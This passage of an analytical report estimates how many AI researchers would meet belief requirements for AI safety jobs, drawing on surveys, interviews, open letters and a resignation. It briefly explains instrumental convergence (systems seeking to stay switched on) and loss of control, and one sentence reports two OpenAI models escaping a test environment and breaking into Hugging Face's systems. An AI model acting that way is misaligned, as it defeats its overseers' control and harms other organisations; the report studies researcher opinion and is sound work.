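The mildest condition an employer could set is that a candidate has no objection to safety research. That condition would keep about 83 of every 100 candidates, because only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time".

### Concern without the vocabulary

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to run a warehouse would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its task after someone shut it down. Much of the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous without anyone intending it depends on this idea.

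In the paper's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, although the abstract gives the figure as only 21%. For the alignment problem, 47% said they knew it well or fairly well. These figures are less embarrassing to the field given that 41% of the same experts had little or no knowledge of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses.

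If 77% of the researchers surveyed think researchers should be concerned and only 21% know instrumental convergence fairly well, then at least 56% think researchers should be concerned but don't know the idea that well. An interviewer who mistook ignorance of the idea for indifference would reject more than half of those surveyed despite their concern. The MATS Research interviewers suspected some managers of making this mistake.

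The people who knew least were also the least worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Another of the four ideas was scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

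Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. The correlation is too weak to support much of that, since familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that 5% must come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms best and worried most. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, because a researcher who finds the subject silly has little reason to read about it. A short reading that Field gave respondents partway through the survey barely changed their views.

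### Whether safety research deserves more priority

The AI Impacts surveys asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. In 2016, 49% of respondents answered "more" or "much more". The share rose to 69% in 2022, and Grace and colleagues report 70% for 2023. ChatGPT launched between the last two surveys and seems to have made almost no difference to this answer.

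The 70% figure probably overstates the share who want more research on catastrophe, so it is probably too high as an estimate of the pass rate for a concern requirement. The question defines safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Its examples include research on existential risk, but also on making models easier to interpret, on bias in models, and on policy. Someone who cares only about bias could therefore answer "much more".

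The share who want more safety research could also understate how many researchers are worried. The question asks about a change from the present level, so a researcher who considers extinction a serious danger but thinks safety research already has enough money and people would answer "about the same". Safety research grew a good deal between 2016 and 2023. If researchers' views on the right amount had stayed fixed, the share who wanted more should have fallen, but it rose by 21 points.

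A narrower set of questions began with an argument from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. He describes a version of the alignment problem in which a system told to maximise some measure will sacrifice anything the measure leaves out if doing so improves the score even slightly. For example, a system told to cut a factory's costs would accept any amount of pollution unless its instructions counted pollution as a cost. A more capable system would do this more thoroughly, and people would find it harder to correct its instructions afterwards.

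In 2023, 41% of respondents who saw the argument said the problem it describes is very important, and another 13% said it is among the most important problems in the field. Most (57%) thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

Those answers are compatible. A researcher may think a problem is important but too early to work on, because the systems it concerns don't exist yet, or too hard for her own effort to help. She would pass almost any requirement that applicants be concerned about AI risk, but she might not consider taking the job, and the hiring pool includes only people who would. The 54% is therefore a better estimate of how many researchers accept the argument for alignment research than of how many would do it.

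### The one greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in science and technology studies at University College London, thought earlier surveys had wrongly treated AI researchers as forecasters. They wanted to hear researchers' concerns in their own words. In June and July 2024 they sent a questionnaire to 99,516 people who had AI papers on a preprint server. About 7.6% started it, and 4,260 gave usable answers. Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

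The team read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories. An answer that raised several concerns could go into as many as three, so the published shares add up to about 137%. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk ranked roughly sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people, just below the lack of transparency in AI models and just above overuse.

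The size of each category depends on how finely O'Donovan and colleagues divided the answers. A priority requirement covers both extinction and loss of control, but they counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Together the two categories cover between 4.0% of respondents, if everyone in the smaller one was also in the larger, and 7.4%, if nobody was in both. Three other categories might contain a few more people who would pass: "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding all three to the 7.4% gives a ceiling of 12%.

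The true figure must be well below the ceiling, because many answers in these categories have little to do with catastrophe. The sample answer for "advanced AI" is only "I think the most interesting one is AGI". Even the sample answer for alignment and control is about people using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves their interests, which could describe a bank's lending software. An employer that requires candidates to see AI risk as a priority would probably keep about 5 of every 100 researchers like these.

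### What the other 97% think

Most people who named another worry could also be worried about extinction, because the question allowed only one answer. Someone worried about both mass unemployment and extinction had to pick one or try to fit both in. Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them. Researchers may also have named the harm they thought most likely rather than the worst one. Misinformation is already common, and a person could reasonably worry more about a certain harm today than about a 10% chance of a far greater one at some unknown date.

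The probability surveys suggest that many researchers are in this position. About 47% of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. If the two surveys reached similar people, and at most 12% would meet a priority requirement, then at least 35% of researchers would meet a 10% threshold but fail the priority requirement.

Academics' reluctance to speculate may lower the number further. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic describes a meeting that FAR.AI organised in October 2026, where the academic researchers disliked speculating about the far future. The academic attributes this to the "AI winters", when AI researchers had a bad reputation for promising too much, after which the field came to value rigorous results over predictions. This is one person's impression, but 77% of the London survey's respondents worked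 in universities or research organisations. Some of them may think extinction is possible and still feel foolish writing it in a survey answer.

The other 97% aren't necessarily alarmed about existential risk either. One respondent whose answer was classed as malicious use wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and feared what people would do with much less clever systems. Another 5.1% worried most about hype, a larger share than named existential risk, and many of them would presumably fail even a requirement to be concerned about AI risk.

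Of the respondents, 51% thought AGI was inevitable. About 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable. An employer that recruited only people who expect AGI would therefore still find that about 19 in 20 had some other main worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to long-term, speculative risks. In their view, researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", a term from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as a potential superintelligence, and worry mainly about how people will use it. They want policymakers and researchers to work together on harms that already concern the public. They also warn against reading too much into the results, because respondents will have understood the questions in different ways and people interested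 in such questions were more likely to reply.

The evidence supports them on priorities, since very few researchers put extinction first, even though it dominates some public debates about AI. But Responsible AI UK's summary of the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the question was only about what worried researchers most, not whether they were concerned about extinction.

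The London survey also found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, while only 9% thought the risks greater. Many of the 87% could still pass a belief requirement. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, and Grace and colleagues found that 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Optimists who would pass a 5% threshold therefore made up about 33% of all respondents, which is more than half of the 58% who would pass it.

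### Sorting researchers by attitude

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Luye Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about the risks and benefits of AI. Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. The researchers then name the groups themselves. They compared the scientists with members of the public:

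| Group | AI scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The ambivalent group sees both high risks and high benefits, so about 41% of the scientists would meet a requirement that candidates think AI carries large risks of some kind. If the sceptical group also sees high risks, as its name suggests, the share would be about 50%. These figures are rough, and the requirement is very broad. The study covered AI's effects on society in general, so a scientist could fall into the ambivalent group because of worries about privacy and jobs. The most common attitude among AI scientists combines high hopes with serious worries, so an employer that wants recruits to take the risks seriously has far more candidates if it accepts people who are also enthusiastic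 about the technology.

O'Donovan and colleagues mention a smaller survey, answered by 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. This result can't supply a pass rate, because a person might reject the direct pursuit of AGI as either dangerous or a waste of money, and hardly anyone would object to an acceptable level of risk. Field's survey also has a 77% figure, but it measures something different.

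The same survey is more relevant to employers such as Google DeepMind's safety team, which wants people who think AGI might come soon. Of the members, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Field also found that only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce it. People with these doubts might still expect a new method to succeed within a few years, so the share who would not meet DeepMind's condition could be much smaller than three quarters.

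These answers may also be out of date. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by late 2026 it had become very hard to find specific tasks that AI researchers would confidently say AI could not do any time soon. A belief requirement that includes short timelines probably excludes fewer researchers now than it would have when these surveys were done.

### Wanting a slowdown and wanting to do safety work

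On 7 November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey found less support for a slowdown. Roughly a third of respondents thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, and slightly more preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the two results are too different to compare precisely. "Slowing or stopping" combines two very different positions, since slowing might mean a few months of extra testing and stopping might mean an international ban.

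Even a reliable majority in favor of a slowdown would not show how many people would meet a safety job's requirement to believe in AI risk. People can want AI to slow down because it threatens employment, uses too much electricity or gives a few companies too much power. Such worries are common. In the London survey, about twice as many researchers named jobs as their greatest worry as named existential risk, and slightly more named the concentration of power.

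Support for safety research doesn't imply support for a slowdown either. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority, about twice the share that wanted slower progress. If the people who answered the two questions were similar, at least 35 of every 100 wanted more priority for safety research but didn't want slower progress. They might think that better safety methods will make a slowdown unnecessary, or that a country that slows down will just fall behind its rivals. One of Field's respondents complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions on AI while "enemy nations" were already overtaking it.

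O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to worry most about alignment or existential risk. A recruiter who looked for candidates in this group would find more people worried about these risks, but also more people who want the technology to arrive sooner.

The attitude an employer needs depends on the job. ControlAI and MIRI campaign for or study ways to halt the most dangerous development, so a candidate who opposed any slowdown would be out of place at either. A researcher who wants frontier development to stop might meet every belief requirement published by Anthropic or OpenAI and still refuse a job there, because each company's main business is building frontier models. The majority in the November survey could therefore include some of the people who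 are most worried about AI and least willing to do safety research at the companies that employ many safety researchers.

People can also hold opinions about pace without acting on them, because these opinions mostly concern what governments and companies should do. The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* treats researchers' concern as established and proposes a survey of the circumstances in which they would act on it. It also proposes a conditional pledge committing researchers to slow capabilities research at some personal sacrifice. Accepting a job offer is also a personal decision, and a strong belief may not be enough to make someone accept. The academic who attended the FAR.AI meeting describes colleagues who say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

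## Who answered the surveys, and how qualified researchers differ

In October 2023 AI Impacts sent its survey to 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. The pass rates calculated from that survey describe only those people. An employer needs the pass rate among everyone it could hire, including the many people who ignore survey invitations and the good engineers who weren't invited because they have never published a paper.

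### Response rates

The response rates of 15% in 2023 and 17% in 2022 are low for surveys in general. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. But it also found that surveys sent to more people had lower response rates, and suggested a rate of about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people.

Most other surveys of AI researchers have had lower response rates. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers emailed authors from leading machine learning conferences in May 2024, telling them only that the survey was about AI, and 582 people replied (6.2%). In Field's survey, about 10% of the people emailed took part, and in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 4% of those contacted gave usable answers.

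AI Impacts has published its 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the 2023 answers are no longer the newest in the series. But 2023 is still the best year for judging what the missing answers might have been, because that year Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of the people who hadn't replied.

### How far the missing answers could move the pass rate

If a fraction r of the researchers invited respond, and a fraction p of those respondents pass, then respondents who pass make up rp of everyone invited. Nobody knows how the other 1 − r would have answered, so the true pass rate could be as low as rp, if none of them would pass, or as high as rp + (1 − r), if all of them would. With a response rate of 15% and a pass rate of 45% among respondents, the true rate could be from about 7% to 92%.

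This range is 85 points wide because 85% of the people invited didn't reply. Inviting ten times as many researchers would not narrow it unless a larger share answered. One critic of the 2023 survey pointed out in a forum discussion that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. Even at 60%, the range would be 40 points wide, so those journals also have to assume that nonrespondents are not too different from the people who answered.

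Neither end of the range is believable, since each would require more than 15,000 researchers to agree with one another. A milder assumption is that nonrespondents have half the odds of passing. The odds are the number who pass divided by the number who fail, so if 45% of respondents pass, their odds are 45/55, or 0.82. Half of that is 0.41, which is a pass rate of 29%. The overall pass rate is then 0.15 × 45% + 0.85 × 29%, or about 31%.

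The same calculations with the published 2023 results give:

| Condition | Respondents who pass | Widest possible range | If nonrespondents have half the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10%, general question | 47% | 7% to 92% | 33% |
| At least 10%, loss-of-control question | 51% | 8% to 93% | 37% |
| At least 10%, hundred-year question | 41% | 6% to 91% | 28% |
| At least 10%, "extremely bad" outcome | 38% | 6% to 91% | 26% |
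| Wants more priority for safety research | 70% | 11% to 95% | 56% |
| Thinks alignment very important or more | 54% | 8% to 93% | 40% |

The estimated pass rate would fall proportionally more under stricter conditions. On the general question, it would fall from 60% to 45% at a 5% threshold and from 23% to about 14% at a 25% threshold.

### Whether worried researchers were likelier to reply

Halving the odds is an arbitrary choice, and it implies that authors worried enough to pass a 10% threshold were about 1.8 times as likely to reply as other authors. If 47% of respondents but only 33% of all authors would pass, then about 21% of the authors who would pass replied, compared with 12% of the rest.

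In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thought a ratio of three was implausible and even two would surprise him, because the largest differences between demographic groups were around 1.5. A ratio of 1.5 would lower the 47% on the general question to 37%, a ratio of two would lower it to 31%, and a ratio of three to 23%. For the true rate to be as low as 10%, the ratio would have to be eight, with about 70% of worried authors answering an unsolicited email, compared with 9% of everyone else.

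People's views on a topic can only affect whether they answer a survey if they know the survey covers it. In their invitation, Grace and colleagues said their survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

Some recipients could still have guessed the topic from the invitation, which included the organisers' names and links to earlier, widely publicised surveys. In 2022 Grace sent the invitation with several combinations of logos, including MIRI's, which a researcher who knew the field would associate with warnings of extinction. Each combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. AI Impacts admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation varied too.

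Payment should also have reduced the bias, because someone who answers for $50 doesn't need to care about the subject. Grace and colleagues offered the money to everyone because, in a pilot, the group offered it replied at a substantially higher rate than the group offered nothing.

Few people can have quit because they objected to the questions. Of those who started, 95% finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 left because they found the idea of extinction absurd, counting them as failures would lower the pass rate on the general question from 47% to 40%.

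AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part, but doubts that many of the respondents were safety researchers. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and nearly all safety researchers would presumably give that answer. Even if all of those respondents passed the 10% threshold, 41% of the remaining respondents would also have passed it.

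The best evidence against a large bias comes from people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about those effects. Their median risk probability was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a subject is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they are worried about it. However, with a median of 5%, anywhere from almost none to half of the group could have given 10% or more, so this is much weaker evidence against bias in the pass rates at higher thresholds.

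It also can't detect sceptics who refused to take part, as Thomas Dietterich did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused an earlier survey, which Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they then chose 28 nonrespondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, and none was especially sceptical about when human-level AI would arrive. But three people are too few to support a conclusion, and the other 25 still didn't answer.

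In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined its survey could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research, including long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. A tiny informal poll suggested that opinions might account for about 10% of nonresponse. If a tenth of nonrespondents stayed away because of their opinions and none of them would pass, while the rest resembled respondents, the pass rate on the general question would be 43%. If, in addition, everyone with a special interest in the subject had replied, it would be about 38%.

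The half-odds figure of 33% therefore looks pessimistic, and the true rate for authors in 2023 was more likely around 40%. A better estimate would need a better experiment. The critic in the forum discussion suggested offering $100 to a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people instead of $50 to everyone. An organiser replied that they had tried $100 the year before and it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. Even so, AI Impacts has since listed much higher payments for some respondents as a way to measure the remaining bias. If the extra respondents this attracted answered like everyone else, there would be less reason to worry about the people who never reply.

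### Seniority, region, field and employer

Even with a perfect response rate, people who publish at a machine learning conference are not the same group as the people a safety team would hire. Many are students, and many work on problems that have little to do with safety, so it helps to know whether opinion on AI risk varies with the qualities employers care about.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The survey therefore underrepresents experienced researchers and industry researchers, the people many safety employers most want. This distorts the pass rate only if those groups' views on AI risk differ from other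 researchers' views.

On seniority, Grace and colleagues conclude that it made little difference to how people rated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their figures mostly support this:

| Group | Gave at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome |
| --- | --- |
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
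| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Citations make almost no difference to the share, but time in the field might. The share falls steadily with experience and is about ten points below average among people with 20 years or more. Grace and colleagues don't give the sizes of these groups. When they split respondents by citations for a question about timing, each quarter contained only about 60 people. In a group that small, sampling error alone can move a share by 12 points either way. An employer looking for veterans might expect a slightly lower pass rate, but the evidence is weak.

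Region mattered more. On the direct questions about extinction, the median answer was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those from North America and Europe. As with the loss-of-control question, the medians exaggerate the difference. At least half of the Asian group must have answered 10% or more. Since that group made up roughly two fifths of respondents, and about 47% of all respondents answered 10% or more, as many as 45% of the rest could have done so too. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, so correcting for region would slightly raise the overall share answering 10% or more. On the outcome question, the median was 5% for every region.

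Female respondents generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so they would presumably pass high thresholds less often. Women also responded at a lower rate, but they were only about one in ten of the authors, so this can't have changed the totals much.

There is little evidence on how subfields differ. Forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence differed by only about three months between authors from the two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and authors from the four added venues, some of which cover a wider range of AI. The detailed figures for that comparison don't include risk. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues of people who publish on computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. Only 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as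 all-out nuclear war.

Surprisingly few language researchers in Michael and colleagues' survey found such a catastrophe plausible. In the AI Impacts survey, 41% of respondents put the chance of extinction in the next hundred years at 10% or more, and anyone who believes that should find one plausible. Language researchers may be more sceptical. But Michael and colleagues ran their survey before ChatGPT came out, their question seems to exclude catastrophes caused by people using AI as a weapon, and only about 5% of the people they wanted to reach took part.

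University and industry researchers did not clearly differ in their answers. Both groups gave a median of 5% on the outcome question and on the direct questions. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about extremely good outcomes, with a median of 12.75% compared with 10%. The shortage of industry respondents therefore probably had little effect on the results.

### Interviews at the frontier

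"Industry" covers everyone from a bank's data scientist to the people who train the largest models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with researchers closer to the second group. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Of the 25 people interviewed, seven worked at frontier companies (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

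The subject was AI that does AI research. If each such system could design a better successor, progress might accelerate beyond human control, a scenario called an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many said this was because it would speed up every other danger.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. They more often thought automating research would take conceptual breakthroughs, while the frontier researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement. All the frontier researchers reported regular discussions of the subject at work, but one doctoral student said that an academic who raised it risked being thought "a bit of a crackpot". Some academics may therefore be more worried than they admit to colleagues, and an anonymous survey might identify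 more of them than a recruiter would in conversation.

The result of 20 out of 25 in Field and colleagues' interviews does not show that 80% of researchers would meet a requirement to believe in AI risk. The team found seven interviewees by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through referrals and professional contacts, including some from the MATS fellowship. Of 182 people invited, 157 did not take part. The interviewers also asked directly how the risk from automated research compared with others, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues let people name their own worries. A person might also call automated research the most urgent risk from AI while putting the chance of extinction at 2%.

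Field alone devised the categories for the interviews, and used an AI model to sort some of the answers, so another reader might have reached slightly different counts. The three researchers sought out contrarians and make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

The interviews are better evidence about the reasons for disagreement, and they show that people who can do frontier research hold both views. One research scientist at a frontier company expected gradual change rather than a sudden event that "one day somebody will try". A strict belief requirement could exclude someone like this scientist, no matter how many others at the company would pass.

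The interviews also suggest why company researchers as a whole might look like academics in a survey while those at frontier companies do not. Several people at frontier companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. More sceptical interviewees explained the optimism about progress differently, saying that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

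### Whether the best candidates are more worried

An average pass rate can mislead an employer that hires only the best people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers could do a job, that 470 of them would pass the requirement, and that the employer wants only the 100 most skilled:

| | Would pass | Would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Other 900 | 410 | 490 |

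The average pass rate is 47%, but it is 60% among the best, so the requirement excludes 40 of the employer's 100 preferred candidates instead of 53. If the most skilled were less worried than the rest, perhaps only 30 of the best would pass, along with 440 of the others. The average would still be 47%, but the employer would lose 70 of the 100. The best are such a small part of the group that the average could be 47% whether all of them passed or none did.

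The available data show no clear link between skill and belief. Authors with at least 1,000 citations, a proxy for skill, passed a 5% threshold at nearly the same rate as everyone else (59.0% compared with 57.8%), though the small samples could hide a difference as large as the one in the table. Citations are also a poor measure of what safety teams want. They build up with age and depend on how fashionable a subject is, and a heavily cited paper on image recognition is little evidence that its author could choose a good question in alignment.

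The evidence of a link is somewhat stronger for familiarity with the subject. On the direct extinction questions, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This affects the pass rate less than it might seem to. Hardly anyone answers exactly 9%, so about half of the first group must have given 10% or more, only slightly above the 47% for everyone. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more.

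Grace and colleagues also report a much larger gap on the outcome question. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another of their tables gives the more thoughtful group a median of 5%, so the two tables can't both be right. The 71% would also mean that almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount about the subject answered above 10%, since only 38% of all respondents gave at least 10%. An employer shouldn't rely on the 71% as evidence that nearly all informed candidates will pass.

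No comparable survey covers engineers who don't publish, though they matter a great deal to employers such as Anthropic, which hires many people from outside machine learning. The closest group is the industry researchers in the AI Impacts survey, whose median was the same 5% as the academics', but they are published authors too. A safety team hiring someone to run its servers can apply the published researchers' pass rate only if it assumes that a good infrastructure engineer worries about AI about as much as the average conference author does.

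## What researchers do: applications, public statements and resignations

Surveys of published authors miss many of the engineers whom safety teams hire, and respondents can give an estimate of 10% without any consequences. Behaviour offers a partial check on both problems. Engineers and executives sign public letters whether or not they publish, and people who sign a letter, leave a job or spend a weekend on an application usually give something up. But people act for several reasons at once, and the number who acted means little without the number who could have.

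### Signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote of "a real risk" that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

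The list grew quickly. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers. The statement's page later listed 1,171, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison was quoting 1,324.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the early signers at three companies by the number of employees each had on LinkedIn:

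| Employer | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Some of these headcounts are uncertain. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, put Anthropic at around 3,000 employees in May 2026, which would mean 18% of its staff signed. The Google signers listed their employer as Google, and at least one works in its cloud business, so a few of the 199 don't belong in a comparison with Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees in February, so LinkedIn's total may be too high, unless the company grew before LinkedIn's count.

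The share of technical staff who signed would be more useful to an employer hiring researchers, but nobody can calculate it properly from these figures. LinkedIn's totals include all staff, and the signers include a recruiter, an account executive and several programme managers. Many other signers gave no job title, and 267 of the first 1,134 gave no name. If half the staff at the three companies were technical and every signer was too, about 8% of technical staff would have signed.

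Even 8% is far below the 47% of authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey who put the risk at 10% or more. But frontier staff could still be just as worried as those authors, because a petition records only agreement. A researcher who read the statement and rejected it can't be told apart from one who was away and missed it. If every signer met a mild concern requirement, the share of all staff who would meet it could be anything from 4% to 100%.

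### What the signers agreed to

As thezvi points out, people could support the statement "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". It doesn't mention extinction, give a risk probability or call for a slowdown now. He also thinks it shows unmistakably that many employees are terrified. Some signers' comments support him, but the number of signatures doesn't, because the wording is mild enough that even slightly worried people could have signed.

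Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI development, but that there should be a plan for doing so. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposes stopping and wants to reduce "tail-risks", meaning unlikely but extreme outcomes. An employer with a 10% threshold would probably accept Gao, but would have to ask the other two for their estimates. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from the comments that signing did not mean agreement. Only 76 of the 1,171 signers left a comment, and those with strong feelings were presumably the most likely to write one.

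Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers. He told Nolan that they were concerned about how the technology was advancing but didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). That view roughly matches a concern requirement, which most safety employers set, but falls well short of a priority requirement.

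Some people who are very worried about AI may have refused to sign. Nate Soares of MIRI, who doesn't work at a frontier company, called the statement "softpedaling" and objected that it opened with AI's potential benefits. An OpenAI engineer who agreed with him might have declined to sign, and so might one who put the risk at 40% but thought an international agreement was hopeless.

### How little it cost to sign

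Most signers of "Pacing the Frontier" ran little of the career risk that can come with signing a letter against one's employer. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A doubter at either company might even have signed to please management. Still, nearly a quarter of the early signers stayed anonymous, so some evidently saw a risk in signing.

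Having little to lose by signing can't fully explain the numbers, because OpenAI also backed the statement and its staff signed at only a third of the rate of Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or the statement may have circulated more widely there. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people. As thezvi notes, many more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed, but that is weak evidence that the best researchers worry more if they were asked first.

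An earlier statement drew far fewer signatures from staff at the same companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind as signatories, none of them company leaders. Nine months later, "Pacing the Frontier" got 73 times as many signatures from the three companies. Its demands were much weaker, and employers approved of it. It also came just after two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some researchers may have become more worried between the two statements, but the increase in signatures doesn't imply a comparable increase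 in the number of believers.

Staff also sign letters about other subjects. In February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter asking for limits on military uses of AI, according to Axios' early count. Nearly as many Google employees signed this letter as had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of its first day (191), but only about an eighth as many OpenAI employees did. Perhaps Google has a couple of hundred employees who will readily sign a letter about AI, and a much larger number who won't sign anything.

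The 2023 statement on extinction risk is better evidence of belief because it named the danger. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Anyone who signed sincerely would meet a concern requirement, though not necessarily a 10% threshold or a priority requirement. But the signers were academics, executives and public figures from many countries. Because they weren't drawn from a defined group, we can't calculate even a rough pass rate from the statement.

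### A resignation and the warnings that followed

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his post drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him publicly. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

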